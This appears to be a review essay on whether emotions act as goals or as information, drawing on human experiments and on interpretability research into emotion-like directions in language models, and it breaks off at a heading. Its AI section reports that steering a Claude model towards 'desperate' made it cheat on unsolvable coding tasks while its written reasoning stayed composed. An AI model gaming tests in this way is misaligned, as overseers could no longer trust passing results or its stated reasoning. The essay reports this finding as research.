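The origin of a few responses is fairly clear. Rodents inherit defences against looming shadows and certain predator odours, and they learn to fear a tone. Monkeys learn to fear snakes, but they inherit a readiness to do so. In humans, the capacity to feel good or bad is probably innate, but researchers still disagree about the origin of most separate categories of emotion.

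Even a clearly innate response need not belong to the animal's objective. Evolution could have built the mouse's flight from a shadow in at least three ways, each of which would produce the same dash for the nest on the first day:

| What the mouse inherits | After many harmless shadows | Does it avoid places where shadows appear? |
|---|---|---|
| A reflex that makes it run | It keeps running, unless the reflex tires | No |
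| A low starting estimate for shadows | It stops running as the estimate improves | At first, but not for long |
| A penalty for seeing a shadow | It keeps running if that shortens the penalty | Yes, permanently |

Only the penalty is part of the objective. An experimenter would need both columns to identify it, because a reflex weakened by fatigue can look like a corrected estimate.

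## Do people pursue feelings or use them as information?

People can report how they feel and how they expect to feel, which gives researchers evidence they cannot get from mice. Suppose Maya feels uneasy about a contract she is about to sign. If she is pursuing feelings, she wants to avoid the unease itself, whereas if she is using feelings as information, she treats it as a sign that something may be wrong with the contract. When she remembers that she has just drunk four cups of coffee, the unease is no longer useful evidence about the contract, but it is still unpleasant. A pill that calmed her nerves without giving her any information about the contract would then appeal to her only if she cared about the feeling itself.

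Knowing when a feeling occurs helps to answer this question. Pfister and Böhm describe a distinction between anticipated emotions, which are beliefs about how one will feel later, and immediate emotions, which are felt while deciding. Someone who turns down a job because they expect to be miserable in it seems to be treating misery as something to avoid, but if they turn it down because the interview made them uneasy, they may be treating the unease as evidence. Most real decisions probably involve both. *Time matters* reports two experiments in which current and expected feelings each helped to predict people's choices, and their importance varied with the situation and the person.

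The psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that expected feelings drive all motivated behaviour. Someone writing a grant application can imagine winning the grant, missing the deadline or stopping for lunch, and each imagined state comes with a feeling. The person then does whatever seems likely to lead to better feelings. Shenhav thinks people make decisions to improve how they feel, whereas most theories say that people use feelings to help them make decisions. Shenhav's account is a very strong form of the component reading, because it makes feelings the whole objective.

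### Do past feelings affect later choices?

If feelings are part of what people pursue, people should tend to repeat actions that made them feel good, even when other actions paid just as well. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, reported in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*. In each, people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, learned by trial and error which image paid more, and regularly rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

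The first study recruited 101 students and kept 79 after checks on data quality. They made 126 choices between two images, winning or losing up to $5 each time, and also saw what the other image would have paid. The second study recruited 191 people online and kept 120. Each image now won or lost exactly $2, and its chance of winning drifted over time.

Parr and colleagues first asked what determines how people feel about a result. Suppose someone expects $1 and gets $2, while the image they rejected would have paid $5. They should feel good if feelings depend on the size of the reward (+2), slightly good if feelings depend on the prediction error (+1), and bad if feelings depend on the comparison with the other image (−3). All three theories predict that people feel better when they get more money, so that fact alone doesn't favor any of them.

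The researchers separated the theories by the pattern of effects that each one predicts. If feelings track prediction errors, an extra dollar received should raise the rating by as much as an extra dollar expected lowers it. Suppose the data show that each dollar received adds 3 points and each dollar expected subtracts 1. The prediction error can account for the subtracted point and for one of the 3 added points. The other 2 must come from the reward itself. The same method, applied to seven effects at once, gave these results:

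| Share of the effects on feelings explained by | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Comparison with the other image | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The shares need not add up to 1. All three theories explained something in both studies, but the balance between them changed completely. Parr and colleagues think this was largely due to the wording of the question. Study 1 asked people how they felt in general, while study 2 asked how a particular image or result made them feel. The second question probably drew their attention to the money and away from what they had expected. The result complicates Rutledge's model of happiness, in which prediction errors outweigh expectations, because the size of such effects seems to depend on how researchers ask about feelings. It also conflicts with a recent preprint, *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations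 Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence*.

The second question was whether feelings influence later choices. For each image, the researchers estimated two running averages, one of the money it had paid and one of the feelings that had followed it. They then measured how well a difference in each average predicted the next choice:

| Effect on the next choice | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
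| Past money | 0.71 | 1.59 | 0.29 |
| Past feelings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

If two images in study 3 differ only in past feelings, by one standard deviation, people will choose the one with the better past feelings about 62% of the time. If the images differ only in past money, also by one standard deviation, people will choose the one that paid more about 57% of the time.

Past feelings predicted choices in all three studies. In the first two, however, the feelings were calculated from the payments, so they might have predicted choices only because they reflected something about the payments that the first average left out.

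### Feelings that had nothing to do with the choice

Parr and colleagues designed study 3 to remove that doubt. They recruited 421 students and kept 323. At the start of each round, a box at the top of the screen showed either a win or a loss of $2. Whichever image the student chose, they had a 50% chance of receiving the amount in the box and a 50% chance of receiving the image's own result, which was only −5, 0 or +5 cents.

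The box changed what people expected without changing what the images paid. When it showed +$2, the average payment for the round was about 0.5 × $2 = $1, so getting 5 cents from the image was 95 cents worse than expected. When it showed −$2, the average was about −$1, so the same 5 cents was $1.05 better than expected. Students felt worse about an image's result when the box had offered a win.

They were also less likely to choose that image the next time. This effect was small, about a seventh the size of the effect of the image's payout, but it would not have appeared if only money affected choices. A simulation in which feelings had no influence on choice did not reproduce it. Even the part of people's ratings that money, expectations and the box could not explain helped predict their next choice.

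Study 3 does not show that feelings generally matter more than money. Every image paid the same on average, although the students did not know this, so the payments gave them little useful information. In the first two studies, where some images paid more on average, money had the larger effect. The difference in study 3 was also only just distinguishable from zero.

Parr and colleagues raise a more basic problem themselves. Students may have judged each payment relative to the amount in the box, and this judgment may have caused both the feeling and the later choice. The feeling would then be like a fuel gauge, which falls as the car runs out of petrol but does not make it stop. Parr and colleagues reply that a judgment which determines how someone feels is an appraisal, and therefore already part of an emotional response. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help to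 decide whether the feeling itself affects the choice. If the judgment alone determines people's choices, a drug that abolished the feeling and left the judgment intact would not change them.

If the feeling itself affects the choice, it could do so as a goal or as evidence. Someone who repeats a choice that felt good may want the feeling again, or may have taken it as a sign that the choice was good. *Hidden Reward* proposes that people's reported feelings can reveal how much an outcome is worth to them, which money measures only roughly.

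The students' response to the box does not settle this question, because it was a mistake on either reading. They knew the box had nothing to do with their choice, but they seem to have blamed the image for an unpleasant feeling that the box had caused. That feeling gave them no reason to avoid the image, whether they were pursuing good feelings or using their feelings as evidence.

### Predicting gambles from feelings

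An earlier experiment, reported in *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), used feelings measured in one task to predict decisions in another. The analysis covered 56 people, who rated how they would feel, or did feel, after winning or losing amounts between 20p and £12. They then made about 300 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results.

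The ratings fitted a curve in which the strength of a feeling is proportional to the amount of money raised to the power ρ. For expected feelings, ρ averaged 0.51, so people thought that winning £10 would feel about 1.4 times as good as winning £5. For the feelings they actually had, ρ averaged 0.43, a ratio of about 1.3. People therefore overestimated how much the larger amounts would affect them, which shows that choices based on expected feelings can rest on wrong predictions.

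Each person's curve predicted their gambles better than five models based on money alone, including some that allowed for a personal dislike of risk or loss. The researchers repeated the comparison 100 times with different halves of the data, and the predictions based on feelings were more accurate 99 times.

This is what one would expect if people choose whatever they think will feel best, except that they gave more weight to feelings about losses than to feelings about gains when deciding. Losing an amount felt about as bad as winning it felt good, so someone who simply added up the feelings would be indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing £10. People tended to avoid such gambles because of the extra weight they gave to losses, which would need an explanation if expected feelings were their whole objective. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that losses attract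 more attention when they compete with gains. They also warn that feelings about losses and gains might not be equally strong at higher stakes.

### Unfair offers

Money and feelings conflict more sharply in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or reject the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Many people reject an offer of $1 out of $10, even though this costs them a dollar.

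Vollberg and Cikara reanalysed four experiments with 1,016 participants that Joseph Heffner and colleagues published in 2021. Most participants played versions of a game in which a partner offered them money and they could punish the partner for an unfair offer. They said how they expected to feel before each offer and how they felt after it. Heffner's team called the difference an emotion prediction error. People were more likely to punish an unfair partner when they felt worse than expected. In most of the experiments, the emotion prediction error predicted punishment better than the difference between the money they had expected and the money they were offered. Participants at risk of depression were an exception, and relied more on the money.

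In *Dissociable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 41 people as they played five rounds with each of 36 partners. Surprises about money and about feelings were associated with different brain signals. Feelings mattered most in the first round with a new partner, when people knew least about what to expect, and mattered less as they learned. This pattern is consistent with people using feelings as information, because new information is most useful when people know little.

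The reanalysis casts doubt on the role of the prediction error. Vollberg and Cikara found that how people felt after the offer predicted their behaviour better than the gap between that feeling and what they had expected to feel. In *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues point out that in the brain-recording study, too, only the feeling predicted behaviour when the analysis included both the feeling and the prediction error. They add that a rating of disappointment may already include the comparison with what a person expected, which makes the feeling hard to separate from the prediction error.

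In one of the 2021 experiments, people felt better soon after punishing their partner by rejecting an offer. They might have rejected it in order to feel better, which would make feeling better a goal. They might equally have wanted to punish unfairness and been pleased to succeed. An athlete who trains for years to win a race is also delighted to win, but this doesn't show that delight was the aim.

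### Mistaking the weather for one's life

The best-known experiment on feelings as information tested whether people stop relying on a feeling when they learn where it came from. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) had an interviewer telephone students on sunny or rainy spring days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. Students reported being less satisfied on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, who claimed to be calling from another city, first asked about the weather.

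Schwarz and Clore concluded that people answer a hard question about their whole life partly by checking how they feel at that moment. Once asked about the weather, the students could attribute their low mood to the rain, and they stopped counting it as evidence about their lives. The question did not improve their mood and changed only what they inferred from it. We would expect this if people use a low mood as information, but not if it is just something they try to minimize. The same reasoning applies to Maya's coffee.

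The experiment's result has not held up well. It had 84 participants, about 14 in each of six conditions. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable relationship. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine more tests with larger samples, in which current mood affected life satisfaction much less than in the original experiment, or not at all. If rain barely changes people's answers, asking them about the weather can correct very little.

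These failures concern life satisfaction, on which people may already have a settled opinion. Feelings could still serve as information in less familiar decisions. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* cites experiments in which anger led people to take more risks afterwards and fear led them to take fewer. Both feelings are unpleasant, so a wish to escape them doesn't by itself explain their opposite effects. The difference makes more sense if people take fear as a sign that a situation is dangerous and anger as a sign that they can control it.

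### Acting in order to feel better

Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2007) combined the two roles in one theory. They argued that a full-blown conscious emotion usually develops too slowly to direct what a person is doing, and that it mainly provides feedback. For example, someone who makes a cruel joke may feel guilty when a friend leaves the room. The guilt makes them think about what they did and learn from it. The next time a similar joke occurs to them, they expect to feel guilty, so they keep quiet.

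In this example, the guilt begins as information about a mistake. By the end, the person is acting to avoid guilt, which supports the component reading, but only partly, because the expected guilt might stand in for the harm to the friend. If so, the person would keep quiet even if they knew they would not feel guilty this time.

Experiments with fake drugs come close to testing whether people act to change their feelings. In 1984 Gloria Manucia, Donald Baumann and Robert Cialdini gave people a harmless drink or pill and had them recall sad, neutral or happy memories. They told some of them that the drug would keep their mood from changing for a while, then gave everyone a chance to help a charity. Sad people normally helped more than those in a neutral mood, but not if they believed their mood couldn't change. In 2001 Brad Bushman, Baumeister and Colleen Phillips ran a similar experiment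 on anger. People who had received an insulting review of their work, and who believed that venting anger relieves it, gave the reviewer louder blasts of noise, but not if they thought a pill would stop their mood from changing.

This is some of the best evidence that people pursue feelings, because the pill removed only the prospect of feeling better. The insult was just as offensive with the pill as without it, so any information the anger carried about the reviewer was the same.

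The information view could explain these results if people trust their mood less when they think a drug is affecting it, as the students did when they thought about the rain. But the happy participants in the 1984 experiment helped about as much whether or not they thought their mood was fixed, which counts against a general loss of trust. These experiments also predate routine preregistration in psychology, so large modern replications would be valuable.

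### Elliot and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who apparently could not make decisions after losing his feelings, which suggests that feelings are more than a pleasant or unpleasant extra. Elliot was a successful businessman in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. He still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could not keep to a schedule or hold a job. He lost his savings in a bad business venture and went through two divorces. He discussed all this calmly, and told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

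In the laboratory, Elliot could list many ways to deal with a social problem and describe the likely consequences of each. After one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Another of Damasio's patients with similar damage spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for an appointment. When Damasio finally picked one, the patient agreed at once. Sutskever used a case of this kind when he compared emotions to value functions.

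Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the brain associates it with the bodily state that followed, such as a tense stomach. When the person considers the action again, a trace of that state returns and marks the action as bad, so they can reject it without a long analysis. These markers work like stored values, so Damasio's theory is close to the predictive reading.

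Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to test patients like Elliot. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing each time from one of four decks. Nobody tells them how the decks differ:

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses in ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

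Most healthy players sampled all the decks, preferred A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, mostly kept returning to A and B.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. After some practice, healthy players began to sweat before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they did sweat after winning or losing. Patients with damage to the amygdala lacked both responses.

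The card game helps more than Elliot's indecision in choosing between the two readings. Elliot might have been unable to decide because he could not estimate how good each option was, or because he no longer cared about any outcome. In reinforcement learning terms, the first would be a missing value estimate (V) and the second a missing reward (r), and an agent missing either one would have no basis for choosing. The frontal patients in the card game still reacted to their losses but did not react in advance, which looks as if they had lost the prediction but kept the reward. However, skin conductance is only a rough measure, because it shows arousal but not whether the person feels good or bad.

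### What did the players know?

In 1997 Bechara and colleagues went further and claimed that the bodily signal guides people before they understand the game. They asked ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to avoid those decks and to sweat when about to choose from them. Three of the healthy players never worked out the rules but still chose well, and three of the patients chose badly even after working them out.

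Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague. They repeated the task with healthy players but asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. When players chose well, they could nearly always report knowledge that justified the choice, and their reports often showed a better understanding of the decks than their choices did. This knowledge could explain their success without an unconscious bodily signal. Healthy people also sometimes picked a deck they knew to be bad, so the patients who did this were less unusual than they had seemed.

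Maia and McClelland suggested instead that the patients fail because they have trouble reversing a preference. The bad decks look good at first. A player who draws only from deck B wins $100 eight times in a row before the first loss, of $1,250, and then has to reverse a preference that had paid off. Patients with this kind of damage often have trouble with such reversals in other tasks too. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, and similar patients then played about as well as healthy people.

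Bechara and his colleagues replied that their theory never required the signals to be unconscious. That is fair, but other results weaken the case for bodily signals in particular. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing from those decks. The sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than which choice is bad. Patients with a disease that greatly reduces bodily responses such as sweating have also done well at the original game.

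The critique is largely compatible with the predictive reading, because someone who has learned, consciously or not, that deck B loses money has a prediction of reward. The critics dispute whether a feeling or a bodily state has to carry that prediction. Brain damage also rarely removes only one function, so Elliot's case can show that emotion and good judgment depend on overlapping parts of the brain, but not that he decided badly because he felt little.

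### Pain that does not distress

Patients with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928, and in 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six cases, all with damage that included the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. These patients could recognise a painful stimulus and say whether it was sharp or dull, but they did not pull away normally, and some smiled or laughed during the test.

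If pain were a simple negative reward, a person who felt it should try to stop it. Some people with pain asymbolia fail to react not only to pain but also when someone threatens to hit them. Klein therefore argues that they have stopped caring about their bodies and that their pain may be normal, although they seem to illustrate his own distinction between pain and painfulness by having the sensation without the unpleasantness.

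On Klein's interpretation, pain could be unpleasant because the person judges that their body is in danger and that this matters. The unpleasantness would then be closer to a prediction than to a built-in penalty. The available cases do not show which is right. A person who had lost the penalty for pain and a person who had lost the ability to treat it as a sign of harm would both leave their hand on a pin. One could tell them apart by explaining that the pin was causing an injury. The first person would move because they still wanted to avoid injury, while someone who had stopped caring about their body would not.

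The anatomy is also uncertain. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man with extensive damage to the insula, the amygdala and another region associated with the unpleasantness of pain, who still found pain at least as distressing as other people do. Asymbolia is rare, and most of the evidence comes from brief bedside examinations. This evidence shows little more than that people can feel pain without being distressed by it.

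### Would people choose what makes them happiest?

All this evidence concerns whether feelings are among the things people pursue. Shenhav's stronger hypothesis is that feelings are the only thing people pursue. One way to test it is to ask people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose.

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) asked survey respondents which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, one job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and left time for only six. The two answers agreed in a little over 80% of cases, but the exceptions followed a pattern. For instance, some people expected to be happier with more sleep but still chose the money. Respondents' expectations about other things, such as their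 sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, helped to explain their choices.

These choices were hypothetical, but *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data*, by the same team, studied a real one. The researchers surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, in a system that uses the rankings to assign places. Features such as prestige had different relative weight in the students' rankings than in their predictions of their own well-being. Their predictions of life satisfaction matched their rankings more closely than their predictions of how happy they would feel did.

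Defenders of the component reading can argue that happiness is too narrow a measure. Perhaps a student who picks a prestigious hospital expects to be tired and unhappy there but also proud, and "how happy would you feel?" doesn't measure the pride. This is possible, but the theory can't be tested if its defenders add a new feeling for every choice that doesn't fit. They have to specify in advance which feelings count and how much.

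### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that removes this problem. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, including any feeling. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would not remember plugging in. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things, not merely experience doing them.

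If feelings are the whole objective, refusing to plug into the experience machine is a mistake. Surveys show that most people do refuse, but for mixed reasons. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of the students he asked would not plug in. Many gave reasons that had little to do with reality itself, such as worry that the machine might break down or concern for the people they would leave behind.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) turned the question round to see how much of the refusal was a preference for whatever life people already have. He told students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. What they would find outside varied:

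| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| No description | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Many people seem to value both being in touch with reality and how life feels, and also to prefer what they are used to. If they cared only about reality, nearly everyone would leave, even for the prison. But caring only about how life feels would not easily explain why about half would give up a life they were content with when they knew nothing about the alternative.

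Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were much more willing to accept good feelings that kept some connection with their lives. In their study, 29% would plug into the experience machine, while 53% would take a pill that gave them equally good experiences and let them go on living in the real world. When the pill instead improved their abilities, so that the better experiences came from what they did, 89% would take it.

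A defender of Shenhav's hypothesis could reply that people may refuse to float in the tank because imagining it disgusts them now, even though they would feel wonderful inside it. But then they are using a present feeling to judge a future, rather than choosing the future that would feel best. Their judgment takes account of things they would never feel once they were in the tank.

The same reply is available when a dying parent makes a will. The parent will not live to enjoy the children's security, but might be seeking peace of mind in the meantime. Suppose a pill could supply that peace of mind by making the parent falsely believe that the will was already signed. Most parents would presumably refuse the pill and sign the will, because they want their children to be provided for.

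## What are the emotion-like states of language models?

Chatbots often write that they are happy to help or sorry about a mistake. These reports are weak evidence about what is happening inside them, because chatbots learn to write from text in which people often say such things. But researchers can examine a language model's internal activity and change it directly, which they can rarely do with people.

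### How predicting text could produce emotion concepts

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, written mostly by people. If it gives the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is −ln p, which has no term for emotion.

Representing characters' emotions helps a language model predict text. Suppose a story says that Ben has deleted the only copy of Ana's thesis, and the next words are "Ana screamed". A model that gives "screamed" a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6 (the negative natural log of the probability). A model that represents Ana as furious might give it 0.1 and get a penalty of 2.3. Training therefore favours models that represent what characters feel.

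In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to write the replies of one character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fall back on what it learned about people in the first stage. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance.

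### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in one of Anthropic's models. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. For example, if each list had only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 in the stories about fear and 3 and 2 across all emotions, the "afraid" direction would be (2, 0). They then removed from these directions patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral conversations.

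The directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" signal rises and the "calm" signal falls as the stated dose becomes more dangerous, even though only the number in the message changes.

The researchers also had Claude choose between the two activities in every possible pair from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that produced a stronger "blissful" signal tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced a stronger "hostile" signal tended to score lower (−0.74).

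To test for cause and effect, the team used a method called steering, adding one direction at a time to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

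Steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often. The "desperate" signal rose as attempts failed and fell once a cheating solution had passed the tests. The model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while the "desperate" direction was pushing it towards cheating, so the tone of that reasoning is not a reliable guide to these signals.

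Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The signals mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotion and may return to tracking the assistant's afterwards. The model can still use what it computed for earlier words, but this differs from a mood that persists by itself.

The directions come from pretraining, but post-training changed how strongly they activate. It strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", and weakened more intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Post-training may have different effects in other models. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that Google's Gemma 3 acts more and more distressed when people keep rejecting its answers. The same team found that Gemma, Qwen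 and OLMo models are about equally prone to this before post-training, and that post-training makes Gemma more prone to it.

Anthropic has since released newer models, so these exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

### What other studies found

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on a version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained. In both Gemma and Claude, emotion representations differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this matched human ratings almost as well in Gemma (correlation 0.72) as in Claude (0.81). A model therefore doesn't need assistant training to develop this structure. Arousal also matched human ratings, but only in later layers and when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell does not count that result as replicated. The study did not test steering.

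Structure of this kind is fairly easy to find. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a story was enough to distinguish 12 emotions well, even though the stories never named them. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence about what the model does with it, and the steering results are more informative.

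Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models. This reduced the models' performance at judging whether tweets were positive or negative by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. For film reviews, the extra loss was small enough to be due to chance. The emotion directions contribute to these judgements, but most of the models' performance doesn't depend on them.

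Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested where three small models process good and bad news. A network computes its activations layer by layer. Venkatesh gave each model a neutral sentence about receiving an email from a PhD programme, then replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those from a sentence about being accepted or rejected. The replacement had the most effect 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53–66% of the way through for good news.

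Venkatesh concludes that good and bad news involve separate processes rather than being two ends of one scale. That would count against the view that these models represent valence as a single value estimate. But as Venkatesh acknowledges, words such as "rejected" may simply be easier to recognise early. Steering with the bad-news direction also gave inconsistent results, and in one model it had the opposite of the expected effect.

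### Three interpretations

Suppose a model has failed a coding test four times and its "desperate" signal is high. The signal might be something the model acts to reduce, the model's estimate that it will probably fail, or a representation of how a human-like programmer would behave in that position.

The first interpretation makes the signal part of the model's objective. Neither stage of training needs to include a term for the signal, and the signal cannot be the training reward itself. Butlin explains in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the reward normally arrives after the network has processed an input, so it can change later processing but not the processing it rewards. A model could still have learned to avoid certain internal states for their own sake. The Elo results don't show this, because steering changed how the model represented the activities,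 much as a flattering description might. It did not put the model in a pleasant state for choosing one.

*AI Wellbeing* comes closer, finding that models try to end bad experiences when they can. But characters in stories also walk away from people who insult them, so a model imitating such a character would do the same.

The second interpretation fits the coding tasks well, since "desperate" rose with each failure and fell when the tests passed. An experiment that avoided emotional language also supports it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to find their way through mazes, and extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The two were nearly opposite. The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts. Adding it in unrelated tasks made models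 more uncertain and more likely to refuse or to keep retracing their steps, even if they had not been trained on the mazes. The paper concludes that models already have an estimate of how well they are doing relative to their goals, which reinforcement learning then uses.

Models can also estimate success in a narrower sense. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. Other numbers tracked prediction errors, rising after unexpected progress and falling after a mistake. Switching off the top 1% of the first group in a single early layer lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. The researchers caution that these numbers may also matter for other reasons. The study shows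 that a model can contain something like V and δ, but it doesn't show that either is an emotion direction.

Some results from a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, fit less well. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes how the model's "satisfied" signal rose as it presented an incorrect proof. That could be a mistaken estimate of success, since students are often pleased with incorrect proofs too. A bigger problem is that the emotion signals for tasks the model preferred were related more consistently to arousal than to valence, because an estimate of success should depend on how well things are going rather than how exciting they are.

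The third interpretation, that the signals model a character, explains the widest range of results. The directions come from stories about other people, but they also affect what the assistant does. They exist before post-training and change when the model starts writing about someone else. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction that predicts a model's choices between tasks and is largely the same whichever character the model is playing. Butlin also thinks that evaluative representations of this kind result more from modelling a character than from reinforcement learning.

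Peiris proposes a variant in which the model represents situations, such as having few options left, and the emotion directions only correlate with them. On this view, the "desperate" signal fell after the model cheated because the model was no longer stuck. But appraisal theorists hold that people feel desperate because they judge themselves to be in such a situation, so representing the situation may be hard to separate from representing the emotion. Peiris suggests checking episodes in which a model conceals something and other signals are strong. If the emotion signals did not change there, they would be missing something that drives the behaviour.

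The second and third interpretations can both be true. A model that predicts a character's behaviour needs some estimate of how well things are going for that character. When the character is the assistant, this may amount to an estimate of the model's own success.

### How to separate them

An experimenter could teach a model that one neutral symbol leads to success 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and swap the symbols for a second copy of the model. The emotional wording would then be constant, and the "desperate" signal could differ between symbols only because of what the model had learned about them. Two further tests would change the character and offer the model a way to reduce the signal:

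| Test | Estimate of success | Model of a character | Part of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the 90% symbol instead of the 10% one | Signal falls | Signal falls if the character would care | No clear prediction |
| Keep the chance at 10%, but make the character stoical | Signal stays the same | Signal falls | No clear prediction |
| Let the model reduce the signal by giving up some success | It refuses | It does what the character would do | It accepts |

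The maze experiment resembles the first test, which can't distinguish the first two columns by itself because an ordinary character would also worry about a 10% chance. The second test can distinguish them. The third test corresponds to the pill in the dog example, and the experimenter would have to run it with several characters, including some who would not mind feeling desperate.

### Do these states do what emotions do?

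In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two main functions in living creatures. Emotions help the creature interpret a situation, and they reorganise how it responds while the episode lasts, much as fear does in Cosmides and Tooby's account.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets emotional situations flexibly. But they think a single, consistent direction for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than like fear, because human brain activity during fear varies so much between instances. This objection is not strong, because each direction is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can look consistent even when the individual cases differ widely.

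Their second, more serious objection is that emotion signals change what Claude writes in the same way as any other information in the conversation, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or causing a lasting shift in how it weighs new information. Sofroniew and colleagues focused on the model's choices and behaviour, so their results can't show whether such changes occur. One hint that they might comes from Claude Mythos Preview, where adding negative emotions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while adding positive ones had the opposite effect. However, the researchers imposed those states from outside, and a personality trait such as perfectionism had a similar effect to the negative emotions. Goldenberg and Gross would want to see a lasting change across several kinds of processing.

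### Function and feeling

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and state that these do not imply subjective experience. According to Butlin, a state counts as a pleasant or unpleasant experience only if it concerns something, such as an action or a stimulus, motivates the system to pursue or avoid that thing, and is conscious. A state could meet the first two conditions without being conscious.

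Goldenberg and Gross do not require conscious feeling for emotion, so further evidence about how a model processes information could persuade them that it has emotions. Ortony's definition does require conscious feeling, so experiments on function alone would not be enough to show that a model meets it.

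## What follows for the design of general agents?

The emotion directions that researchers found in Claude emerged from training on text rather than by design, which is one reason it is hard to say whether they are goals or predictions. A designer who builds goals and predictions as separate modules avoids that uncertainty but has to decide which emotions belong in which module.

### LeCun's architecture

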